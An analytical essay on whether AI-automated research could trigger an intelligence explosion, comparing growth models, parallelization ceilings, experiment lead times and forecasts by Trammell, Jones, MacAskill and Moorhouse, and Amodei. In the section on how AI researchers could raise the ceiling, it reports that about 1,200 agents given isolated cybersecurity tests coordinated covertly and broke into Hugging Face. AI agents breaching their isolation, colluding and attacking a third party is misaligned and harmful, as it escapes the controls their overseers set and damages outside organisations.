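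These figures are calculations from the program's rules, because Lifland published no results. The draft's section on lessons from the exercise contains only a placeholder. The AI 2027 forecast did not use the simulation. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and Lifland call the approach promising but say they had no time to explore it in detail. Jurkovic and Lifland wrote a separate program for the published takeoff forecast, which does not include run times for individual experiments.

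The unfinished program also leaves out one of the main ways researchers could adapt. Its teams rank experiments by expected gain for the working time needed, ignoring how long each run takes. This rule makes sense when thinking takes up much of the project. Once thinking takes almost no time, a team should prefer experiments with a high gain per week of running, and choosing short ones would let it complete more each year. Lifland noted that the rule ought to include run time, but simply adding it to the working time had made the results worse.

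## The view that useful parallel work has a ceiling

In Lifland's simulation, a team can run at most three experiments at once. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that research as a whole has a similar limit. In this view, the available tools allow only so much useful parallel work at any moment, and researchers or chips beyond that point add nothing. Unlike Lifland's fixed limit, Trammell's rises as technology improves.

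### The robot factory

A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, because it can do the same thing twice. Doubling research effort doesn't guarantee twice the progress. If two teams produce the same blueprint, the second copy adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first. Extra research effort speeds up progress only if researchers can divide the work into different useful tasks, carry them out simultaneously and combine the results.

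Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots, where engineers are trying to speed up production or lower its cost. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes in parallel. Without a tool like that, extra engineers can't eliminate the time the rounds take.

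In the standard idea production function, a large enough team can finish a given amount of research in any length of time, however short. Suppose the present team would need a year to double a factory's productivity. If λ, the exponent on research labor, is 0.7, a team 5.5 million times as large would do it in ten minutes.

Engineers with better tools, including better robots, might redesign and rebuild the factory much more quickly, so Trammell is not proposing a fixed physical limit. His objection also applies to his own earlier review, with Korinek, of the economics of advanced AI.

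### Serial depth and coordination

According to Trammell, useful parallel work in AI research has a ceiling because experiments have serial depth and because people or AI systems that work together must coordinate.

Even a company with a great many chips could not avoid serial depth by trying every possible model at once and keeping the best, because there are too many possible models. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Training avoids this search by improving one model in a long sequence of steps. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) points out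 that laboratories face the same limit when they wait for long-term outcomes or for slow manufacturing and measurement.

Faster chips would run a sequence of computations in less time. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of an intelligence explosion, which Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, relies on this. It assumes that AI does the work of improving chips, so when chips become twice as fast, the AI researchers do too, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, chip speed becomes infinite after four years. Serial depth doesn't limit progress in this model because every step of the research speeds up along with the chips. A software intelligence explosion takes place on a fixed stock of chips, so it can speed up a sequence only by reducing the computation in it.

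The need to coordinate limits thinking in a similar way. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results, spread out across promising directions and combine their work. Trammell calls the tools and methods that make this possible "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can use more computing power at once. Improving these tools also takes research, so it has sequential steps too.

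### The scarcer of two inputs

In Trammell's model, effective research input is whichever is scarcer: the raw input, or the amount of it that parallelization technology can absorb. The simplest way to put this into the idea production function is

growth rate of technology = a · min(S, M)^λ · A^(−β)

where S is raw research effort, M is the most effort that current tools can use productively at once, and min(S, M) is the smaller of the two. While S is below M, this is the standard equation. Beyond M, extra effort has no effect.

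Suppose AI raises research effort 100-fold, but today's tools let researchers use only 10 times the present effort. With λ = 0.7, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5, instead of the 25 given by the standard equation. A 10,000-fold rise would also speed up progress by a factor of about 5, instead of 631.

Increases of that size are plausible if AI can do the work of expert researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, that OpenAI's chips can generate each day by the about half a million that a model generates on a task that takes a person a working day. The range allows for an error of a factor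 of ten in either direction.

For a company with 2,000 human researchers, that would mean 1,000 to 100,000 times the effort. With λ = 0.7 and no ceiling, progress would be 126 to 3,162 times faster. With a ceiling of 10, it would be 5 times faster at both ends of the range. The initial speedup then depends on M and hardly at all on the size of the AI workforce, but there is very little research on M.

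A ceiling also weakens the argument from slower companies to faster ones. Chan and colleagues give a short version, arguing that because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, a much larger and faster workforce could bring a substantial speedup. In the equation with a ceiling, cutting effort to a tenth makes progress five times slower whether the ceiling is just above today's effort or a thousand times higher. This slowdown therefore shows only that raw effort is the scarcer input today.

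The ceiling can reproduce the limit in the running example, where ten rounds each need an 8-week run and the speedup can't exceed 1.5. With λ = 0.7, this corresponds to tools that can absorb about 1.8 times the present effort:

| Thinking speed | Actual speedup | Ceiling of 1.8, λ = 0.7 | No ceiling, λ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 10 times | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| 100 times | 1.49 | 1.50 | 3.36 |
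| 1,000 times | 1.50 | 1.50 | 6.15 |

The ceiling overstates the speedup from small increases but is almost exact for large ones, which matter for automated research. It also handles extra laboratories correctly, because laboratories and chips count as raw input and adding more of them doesn't raise the ceiling. In the CES function, by contrast, doubling the supply of experiments doubles the cap. A better method that halved the number of rounds would raise the limit on the speedup from 1.5 to 3, and the ceiling from 1.8 to 4.8.

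### Three cases

In the toy model by Eth and Davidson, AI researchers write papers that make AI software more efficient. By the eleventh doubling of the accelerating version, about nine AI researchers share each paper and finish a month's work in three and a half days. If no more than four can usefully work on one paper, every paper takes at least a quarter of a month. From the ninth doubling onwards, the company has more than four researchers per paper, so each doubling takes about a week, however many AI systems the company runs. Software still improves very quickly, but the improvement stops accelerating.

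It would accelerate again if better software also allowed more researchers to share a paper. Trammell distinguishes three cases, according to how quickly parallelization technology improves:

1. It improves at least as quickly as effective research inputs grow. The explosion in the standard models survives.
2. It outpaces the technological frontier without keeping up with research inputs. The explosion still happens but takes longer.
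3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't accelerate indefinitely.

To put numbers on these cases, let the ceiling M rise in proportion to A^q, so that each doubling of software brings q doublings of the ceiling. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, raw effort S rises in proportion to A. If the ceiling is the scarcer input, the growth rate of software is proportional to

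A^(qλ − β)

Growth accelerates if q is above β/λ, which equals 1/r, and stays steady if q equals 1/r. If q is 1 or more, the ceiling rises at least as fast as effort. The second case therefore covers values of q between 1/r and 1. Its lower boundary is the rate at which the effort needed for steady progress rises.

The table uses λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, so r is 1.4 and 1/r is 0.71. In its scenario, AI raises research effort 100-fold overnight, and today's tools can absorb 10 times the present effort. Before the increase, software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for recent gains in training efficiency.

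| Assumption | Time for a 1,000-fold gain | Time for a million-fold gain | Time until software becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation, trend continues | 45 months | 90 months | never |
| Automation, no ceiling | 1.0 months | 1.2 months | 1.3 months |
| Ceiling with q = 1 (case 1) | 4.8 months | 6.1 months | 6.5 months |
| Ceiling with q = 0.8 (case 2) | 7.3 months | 12 months | 22 months |
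| Ceiling with q = 0.71 (case 3) | 8.9 months | 18 months | never |
| Ceiling that never rises (q = 0) | 6.6 years | 216 years | never |

With q = 1 the explosion still happens but takes five times as long, because the ceiling starts at a tenth of the available effort and always stays below it. In the third case, software doubles every 27 days indefinitely, five times as fast as before automation. If the tools never improved, progress would eventually fall behind the old trend, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while useful effort stayed at 10 times its present level.

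Most of these times are too short for research that depends on long experiments. Without a ceiling, a million-fold gain takes about five weeks, less than one 8-week run in the running example. With q = 1 it takes six months, enough for three successive runs. The equation treats the ceiling as an amount of effort and sets no minimum time for anything. Ord showed that growth can't diverge if every pass through the feedback loop takes some minimum time, so with such a minimum q couldn't stay above 1/r forever, even if growth remained faster than exponential for a while.

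The ceiling limits research but not ordinary production. Robots that build robots can double their output by doubling the number of factories, without any new ideas. An economy in which machines make machines could therefore keep growing even after its research had reached the ceiling.

### Why past growth rates can't tell the cases apart

In the standard model, past growth rates show whether automated research would accelerate. If software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, r is above 1. Trammell still considers this evidence informative, because an r below 1 also rules out an explosion with fixed inputs in his model. But if r is above 1, his model can produce any of the three cases.

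He thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough to make raw effort the scarcer input. If he is right, the ceiling has had almost no effect on the data, so a ceiling 10 percent above the research effort of the time would have produced the same history as one a thousand times higher.

The simple equation gives a rough lower bound on q. When research effort grows steadily, software grows r times as fast as effort, and the ceiling grows q · r times as fast as effort. If q were below 1/r, effort would eventually have overtaken the ceiling and progress would have slowed. A long history without such a slowdown suggests that q is at least 1/r, but the third case begins at exactly 1/r, so all three cases remain possible. The bound also fails if the ceiling started far above effort and effort has been catching up since. On the other hand, people tend to develop coordination tools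 when they need them, so q might rise if having many AI researchers made such tools more valuable.

AI would also test the ceiling much more severely than past growth in the number of researchers has. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the AI research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much, at about 7 percent a year, so universities and companies had time to find ways of dividing up the extra work.

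Chan and colleagues' own projection assumes that research never reaches the ceiling. They average estimates for three fields of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster than today after about 17 months. By then software has doubled roughly 8.5 times, so the AI workforce is about 360 times as large as at the start, and the projection treats all of it as useful. A λ of 1.40 also implies that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas Jones introduced the exponent to account for overlapping work, which makes progress less than twice as fast. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about twice as long.

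The paper's supplementary material acknowledges that the standard models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, citing Trammell's longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. Economists have tested these models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion could produce. Chan and colleagues add that some problems must be solved in sequence, so infinite labour can't produce infinite progress. Davidson, whose earlier models use the standard equation, is one of Chan's co-authors.

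### How AI researchers could raise or avoid the ceiling

Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. New copies of an AI system can start with the same weights (the numbers that training produces) and the same information about the project. They don't need years of education, and they can share code, experiment logs and results in machine-readable form.

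If this raised the ceiling in the table from 10 to 100 times the present effort, the initial speedup would be the full 25. In the third case, software would double every five and a half days instead of every 27. Growth would still be exponential, because a one-time jump leaves q unchanged.

Copies of a model can coordinate easily because they have identical weights, but this also makes them think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He calls the lack of diversity among today's AI systems a severe limitation, though he expects developers to overcome it eventually by training copies in different directions and letting them keep learning.

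A security incident in July 2026 offers some evidence that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Estimating the ceiling would require knowing how much more 1,200 agents achieved than 100 would have, and the incident doesn't show that.

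A company could also run fewer AI researchers at higher speed, an option Davidson raised when defending his takeoff model. In the earlier comparison with λ = 0.6, 900 AI researchers at human speed made progress 59 times as fast as one person, and 30 researchers at 30 times human speed made it 231 times as fast. If at most 100 researchers can coordinate usefully, the first figure falls to 16 and the second doesn't change. Faster thinking therefore avoids much of the coordination problem, but it does little about serial depth, since even instant thinking gives a speedup of only 1.5 in the running example.

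Better judgement can reduce serial depth by cutting the number of rounds. Trammell notes that AI systems could improve their research taste much more quickly than people can, and these gains continue even while the ceiling on the amount of work is binding. He also mentions that AI models, unlike human researchers, presumably won't leave a leading company to start a competitor. In some growth models, this would speed up technological progress a great deal.

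For these reasons Trammell makes only a modest claim about the outcome. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and says limits on parallel work won't necessarily prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion, though they are one of the things that determine whether and when it happens. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes the argument more strongly, as a reason a technological singularity could be delayed or even prevented. In the model, prevention requires the third case or a worse one, and nobody has shown that AI research is in either.

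The same newsletter reports a measurement that may reflect improving tools. Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates totaled more than 24 hours on 8 percent of the contributors' days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. An engineer could reach that total by directing several agents at once, which would suggest a rising ceiling, or by using one very fast agent. The estimates also come from AI judges and measure the amount of code written, which may have grown much faster than the progress it produced.

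## How short laboratory experiments can become

Better software can shorten a training run by reducing the computation it needs. Cell cultures and clinical trials cannot be shortened as directly. Some forecasters expect these experiments to keep getting shorter as AI improves research methods, while others expect them to reach a minimum length.

A tenfold speedup would shorten the running example from 120 weeks to 12. Even if thinking took no time, each of the ten runs could last at most 1.2 weeks instead of 8, or 2.4 weeks if researchers needed only five runs.

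### The case for a century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a speedup of at least this size for technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Both values come from earlier work on the whole economy, which assumed a value for λ and used it to estimate β. With these values, technology improves by 1.25 percent a year if research effort grows by 4 percent a year.

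To make a century of progress in a decade, technology must improve ten times as fast. Research effort would first have to jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. It would then have to grow by 40 percent a year to maintain that pace, because ideas get harder to find. After ten years, research effort would be about 600 times its starting level.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. Their conservative scenario starts when AI does as much research thinking as all human researchers together. Companies can no longer increase the size of their training runs, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, because the computing power for running AI doubles each year and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. After ten years it has grown ten-million-fold, and they calculate that this is enough for more than 300 years of progress.

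This calculation counts only thinking. To allow for physical labour, experiments and equipment, they split research effort into two inputs:

growth rate of technology = a · (L^γ · P^(1−γ))^λ · A^(−β)

L is thinking, P is physical labour and equipment, and γ is the weight of thinking. They set γ at 0.7, roughly the share of research spending that goes to labour in US data. If P doesn't grow at all, thinking must first jump 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and then grow by 57 percent a year instead of 40, for a total increase of about 7,000-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, and the table for their conservative scenario gives ten million-fold, a thousand times more. (In the text they claim a larger margin, because there they put the growth in that scenario at ten billion-fold.) With γ at 0.7, the same scenario yields somewhat less than 200 years of progress.

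The margin is this large partly because the equation multiplies thinking by physical input. This implies an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic version that Trammell suggested, for research that must wait for experiments run one after another. In this version, AI researchers do the most easily divided work first, so each additional researcher has less to do, and the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort then makes technology grow about 13 times as fast.

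They concede that this is close enough to ten that the case "no longer seems clear", especially because the logarithmic version ignores that ideas get harder to find. That omission has a large effect. If β = 2.4 is put back and effort grows fivefold a year, the formula gives about 35 years of progress in the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could offset a standstill in particle physics. Researchers in slower fields could develop theory, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. When an experiment is unavoidable, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to designing it and analysing the results. Companies and governments would also have strong reasons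 to fund more experiments, first by moving people into laboratory work and later by building robots.

They add that a fixed lag of a few years between research effort and its results would delay the fast decade without preventing it. This is true of a lag that occurs once, such as the time needed to build the first automated laboratories. A wait that recurs in every round has a larger effect, because starting earlier does not remove it.

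### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (and not the Charles Jones who introduced λ), expects smaller gains. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and combines them like this:

rate of progress = k · (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the amount of each task that gets done, and k covers everything AI doesn't affect. The exponent θ determines how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest. The formula is an ordinary average when θ = 1 and a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest values, when θ = −1. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and AI makes one infinitely productive, the ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean only rises to 2.

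Jones then asks how fast research could go if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do. If a laboratory spends a share s of its budget on these tasks, progress speeds up by at most

(1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. With s = 1/3 and θ = −1, the limit is 2.25. But much of that third pays for microscopes, centrifuges, materials and buildings, which AI can't replace. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, the limit falls to 1.44.

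AI achieves much more if it also takes over tasks that people do now. The limits below again assume that AI is infinitely good at every task it performs:

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25 percent | 4 |
| 50 percent | 9 |
| 90 percent | 225 |

For a tenfold speedup, AI must take over slightly more than half of the human tasks. At 60 percent, it must also become about 100 times as productive as today's research machines, and at 80 percent, about 10 times as productive. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does a few of them.

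Jones's limits are probably too high for research that consists largely of waiting. Amdahl's law gives a limit of 1.5 when AI eliminates a third of the work, but Jones gets 2.25. In his model, the laboratory moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks and gets 1.5 times as much work done on them, which raises the limit by another factor of 1.5. This makes sense if more people can speed up the remaining tasks. More money doesn't make cells grow faster, so if the remaining time is an 8-week incubation, the limit stays at 1.5.

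Budgets are also a poor measure of waiting time. Keeping a dish in an incubator costs very little per week, so a wait that takes up two thirds of a project's time might account for a few percent of its spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of 0.7 for γ has the same weakness because it also comes from research budgets.

The evidence that θ is about −1 comes from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it below zero in every field, with a median close to −1. But they measured how results change with the people on a team, which may not predict what happens when a machine takes over half the work.

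Jones also argues from history in a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*. He points out that statistical software does calculations in seconds that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Economics doesn't seem to have advanced ten times faster since, though he admits that nobody has a good measure of its progress. He similarly expects AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, to help drug designers without making the discovery of cancer drugs ten times faster, because so many of the later steps are experimental.

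MacAskill and Moorhouse cite AlphaFold as evidence for the opposite view, estimating that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce as many protein structures as AlphaFold did in one year. Their estimate covers a single task, so it is compatible with the earlier claim about drugs, which concerns the whole process of finding one.

Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking makes up nearly all the work, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share. He gives no numerical forecasts for individual fields, but suggests that researchers could measure the difference by listing all the tasks in a field and comparing AI with people on each. The AI benchmark PaperBench already does this for replicating 20 machine learning papers, which it divides into 8,316 small tasks. The best AI system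 in the original 2025 test completed 21 percent of the work, but AI has improved a great deal since.

Jones's model also bears on the argument that fast fields can make up for slow ones. Jones thinks bottlenecks occur both among the tasks in a field and among the fields whose products make up the economy. If technology improves by 30 percent a year in half of the economy, 20 times the normal pace, and by 1.5 percent in the other half, a simple average gives 105 years of progress in a decade. A harmonic mean gives about 50 years of progress in the first decade and only about 14 in the next, because the slow half matters more and more. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a note that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive. How much this weakens their argument depends on how easily people can substitute the products of fast fields for those of slow ones.

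### What biomedical researchers wait for

Both models rely on money, perhaps because it is easier to measure than time. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated the time directly. They searched the literature for reports of AI or automation speeding up research and found 20 speedup figures in 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or far higher, above 10 for laboratory work and above 50 for thinking. They took a factor of 2 from the lower group as a realistic estimate for existing AI. The factors in their imaginary project, 100 for thinking and 25 for laboratory work, come from the upper group and are estimates of what highly advanced AI might achieve.

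The high figures come from narrow tasks in favourable conditions. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report. A robotic system picked 2,000 bacterial colonies an hour, more than 20 times the usual rate, but this doesn't make the colonies grow faster. An automated materials laboratory did shorten a physical process. It reduced the time for sintering (heating a powder until it becomes solid) from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes.

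In the imaginary project, biological waits, such as the time cells take to grow or tumours to progress, make up a quarter of the laboratory work. At the same proportion, each 8-week run in the running example would consist of 2 weeks of biological waiting and 6 weeks of handling and measurement. AI that made handling and measurement 25 times faster and thinking 100 times faster would cut each round to 2.3 weeks, a speedup of 5.3 instead of 1.5. The share of biological waiting in a run therefore matters as much as the run's length. The study's figure of a quarter is only an illustration.

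Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked their eight senior researchers about projects they had led. The projects lasted 72 months on average, of which cognitive tasks took 52, or 73 percent. If these tasks took no time at all, the average project would still last 20 months, a speedup of 3.6. This share is almost the same as the 0.7 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for thinking, but their equation sets no limit on the speedup. The disagreement is therefore about whether thinking can replace the remaining 30 percent or so.

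Even the 52 cognitive months include waiting, because the study classifies publication as a cognitive task. It cites a finding that peer review takes 17 weeks, although each reviewer spends only about six hours on a paper per round. Ethics committee approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. The researchers thought AI could plausibly speed up such procedures a great deal, but they were much more doubtful about designing experiments, where all seven who answered found the estimate of 100 too high. Some named waits within the experiment itself, such as drawing blood from 200 people or looking for an effect three months after a treatment.

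Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists more delays. Researchers spend many months breeding mice with the right genes, and some disease models give a first useful result only after the animals have aged. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award.

Institutions cause many of these delays, which could become much shorter without any advance in biology. Blekhman's main example is Capable, a startup that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. The company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Only one of the six parts of its system uses AI to design drugs, and Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganizing the laboratory. A 24-hour turnaround is possible only for tests of effects that appear within a day.

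### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses a concept from economics to describe the same problem. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots add little. Amodei proposes considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much more an activity would achieve if the people or machines doing it were smarter. He assumes a very capable AI, which he describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre. He expects that slow experiments, missing data and regulation would hold it back at first, but that over time it would find ways around many of these limits.

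Amodei, who used to work in biology, predicts that such AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that about one discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways of measuring living things or intervening in them, and he thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He notes that the same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Some of the discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realized it could edit genes.

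The CRISPR example shows that an idea can be missing even when the necessary knowledge already exists. It is weaker evidence about the average idea, because it comes from looking back at a success. For each idea like CRISPR, there may have been many others that looked equally promising and that only an experiment could rule out.

Amodei doesn't expect 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and equipment design have a minimum delay and researchers must repeat them a minimum number of times. Yet he is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Achieving that in 10 years would be the same 100-fold speedup, but a decade has room for 65 successive 8-week runs, while a year has room for only six. In a decade, AI could also pursue a huge number of projects in parallel. Amodei's view therefore resembles a model with a fixed lag more than one with a fixed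 cap on the speedup.

Amodei thinks clinical trials could also become faster, since they are slow largely because they test drugs that barely work. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many people. Recruiting fewer people takes less time, although each person must still be followed for just as long. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in 9 months, and Amodei thinks about 2 months would have been possible. He assumes that developing a drug will take about a year from start to finish, which would allow ten successive attempts in ten years, and he thinks a few will usually be enough.

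Jones applies his model to Amodei's country of geniuses and finds that, with θ = −1, it can't produce a tenfold speedup if more than about half of today's human research tasks have to happen outside a computer. Amodei expects AI to do nearly everything a biologist does, including running experiments through robots or by telling people what to do. In Jones's model, a technician who follows an AI's instructions is still doing a human task, so Amodei's forecast depends heavily on robots or on new methods that need less laboratory work.

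### Ways to shorten or avoid a wait

The table compares several ways of dealing with the 8-week run, using the running example and assuming that AI also makes thinking 100 times faster:

| Method | Assumption | What it changes in the models | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated laboratory | Ten times as many experiments at once | Supply of experiments | 1.49 |
| Faster physical process | Every run half as long | Gestation lag | 2.97 |
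| Simulation | Computation replaces half the runs | Share of the work that AI can speed up | 2.97 |
| Better choice of experiments | Half as many rounds | Serial depth, or research taste | 2.99 |
| Faster process and better choice | Runs half as long, half as many rounds | Gestation lag and serial depth | 5.94 |
| Earlier proxy measurement | A 1-week test in nine rounds, a full run in the last | Gestation lag | 6.90 |

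A model with a single parallelization exponent, λ, cannot represent any of these changes separately, so a forecaster who expects them can only choose a higher λ.

**Automated laboratories.** Robots increase the number of experiments a laboratory can run. In a model that treats experiments as a scarce input, this raises the cap on the speedup. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* predicts that the number of experiments will be the main limit in biomedical research, robotics and chip design. If so, more laboratories would help a great deal, though they would not shorten the successive rounds in the running example.

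Robots can still save calendar time by working at night and by starting the next round as soon as the last one ends. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a protein engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays. The project's scientists estimated that better planning could cut this to two months and continuous operation to one or two weeks, which suggests that much of the original time was not spent waiting for biological processes.

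**Faster processes.** Changing the physical conditions can shorten the run, as in the sintering example. This lowers the gestation lag, and lowering the minimum lag speeds up long-run growth. Chemists can often raise the temperature or use a more reactive ingredient, but living cells tolerate only small changes. Researchers can sometimes switch to a faster-growing organism instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a bacterium that reportedly doubles in less than ten minutes, whereas human cells in a dish typically take about a day. Ten doublings would take under two hours instead of about ten days, but researchers can't use bacteria to answer most questions about human tissue.

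Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a projection that self-driving laboratories, in which AI plans the experiments and robots perform them, could speed up the discovery of materials and molecules by 10 to 100 times. The projected gains are a factor of 2 from robots, 5 to 20 from better choice of experiments, up to 100 from faster processes and 2 to 3 from continuous operation. The highest values multiply to 12,000, so the overall range of 10 to 100 can't be based on a laboratory getting all of them at once. The largest gain, from faster processes, comes from shortening runs and is the least likely to carry over from chemistry to living things.

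Simulating an experiment instead of running it replaces the wait with computation, which AI can speed up. In Amdahl's law, this raises f, the fraction of the work that becomes faster. In Jones's model, it raises the share of tasks that AI performs. In growth models with a lag, it makes part of the feedback almost immediate, which can be enough for growth to diverge.

Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately consider only the methods that laboratories use now, so their results are little help in judging how far simulation could go. AlphaFold shows that simulation can replace a great deal of slow laboratory work on one problem. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that scientists had already measured, and it predicts a protein's final shape without fully explaining how the protein behaves. Simulation may also not work at all for some systems. Amodei notes that small errors grow exponentially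 in a chaotic system, so an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.

Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign of an effect instead of waiting for the effect itself. For example, they might measure a blood protein after a week instead of symptoms after two months. Amodei hopes that AI will develop cell and animal models that predict outcomes in people much better. He considers such models especially important for drugs against ageing, which otherwise take decades to show their full effect. He also notes that researchers might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without knowing it, because nobody would yet have lived long enough to prove it.

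The last row of the table assumes that a 1-week test is enough for nine rounds and that a full 8-week run confirms the final result, so the project takes 17.4 weeks. If half of the confirmations fail, and each failure requires another short test and full run, the average rises to about 26 weeks and the speedup falls from 6.9 to 4.5. A proxy measurement therefore saves the most time when it agrees closely with the outcome it stands in for, which researchers can establish only by running enough full-length experiments.

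AI could reduce the number of rounds needed by choosing experiments better, though each run would take as long as before. It could design a first round that answers more questions, so that the second can concentrate on the important ones. The AI Futures Model treats this as better research taste, and in Trammell's model it raises the ceiling on useful parallel work.

The effects of shorter runs and fewer rounds multiply, so halving both raises the speedup in the running example to about sixfold, which is still less than tenfold.

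## How much research has to be done in sequence

The running example has ten rounds because the plan for each experiment depends on the result of the one before. People disagree about how common such dependence is in real research. A reader of Greenblatt's comparison between slow and fast companies suggested picturing research as a tree of dependent steps. Extra researchers barely speed up the work if the tree is deep and narrow, but if it is wide, a company with enough computing power can work around any slow step. The reader thought people were mostly trading guesses about the tree's shape. The reply was that people would learn less from modeling such a tree than from looking at how much AI companies already do in parallel.

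*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues for the deep tree, in which new insights come one after another. On this view, running more copies of an AI doesn't produce insights sooner, though the copies can share routine engineering. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could still fit a year of insights into a few days. But in the running example a year of research includes about 35 weeks of waiting for experiments, which faster thinking doesn't shorten.

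There is an analogy in computer science. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems, including simulations of physical systems, consist of steps that cannot run efficiently in parallel. The argument is about computations with a fixed goal, whereas researchers can choose a different experiment or question.

### The cost of running every follow-up in advance

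Running the follow-up to every possible result in advance saves time, but the number of experiments grows quickly with each added round. With ten possible results per round, finishing three rounds in the time of one takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments, and the laboratory uses the results of only three.

In general, if each experiment has b possible results and the laboratory runs N experiments at once, the number of rounds it finishes in the time of one is

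rounds = log_b(1 + (b − 1) · N)

With b = 10, each further round takes about ten times as many experiments. The speedup therefore grows only with the logarithm of throughput, whereas the idea production function makes it grow with a power of research effort. The table compares the two, using λ = 0.4, which one participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's comparison called about the harshest penalty they had heard of:

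| Experiments at once | Rounds finished, ten possible results | Rounds finished, two possible results | Speedup from the power law, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 111 | 3 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 1,111 | 4 | 10 | 17 |
| 11,111 | 5 | 13 | 42 |
| 1,111,111 | 7 | 20 | 262 |

If each experiment has two possible results, the tree of follow-ups and the power law give nearly the same predictions up to about a hundred experiments at once, so we could not distinguish them using evidence from increases of that size. At a million experiments, their predictions differ by a factor of 13.

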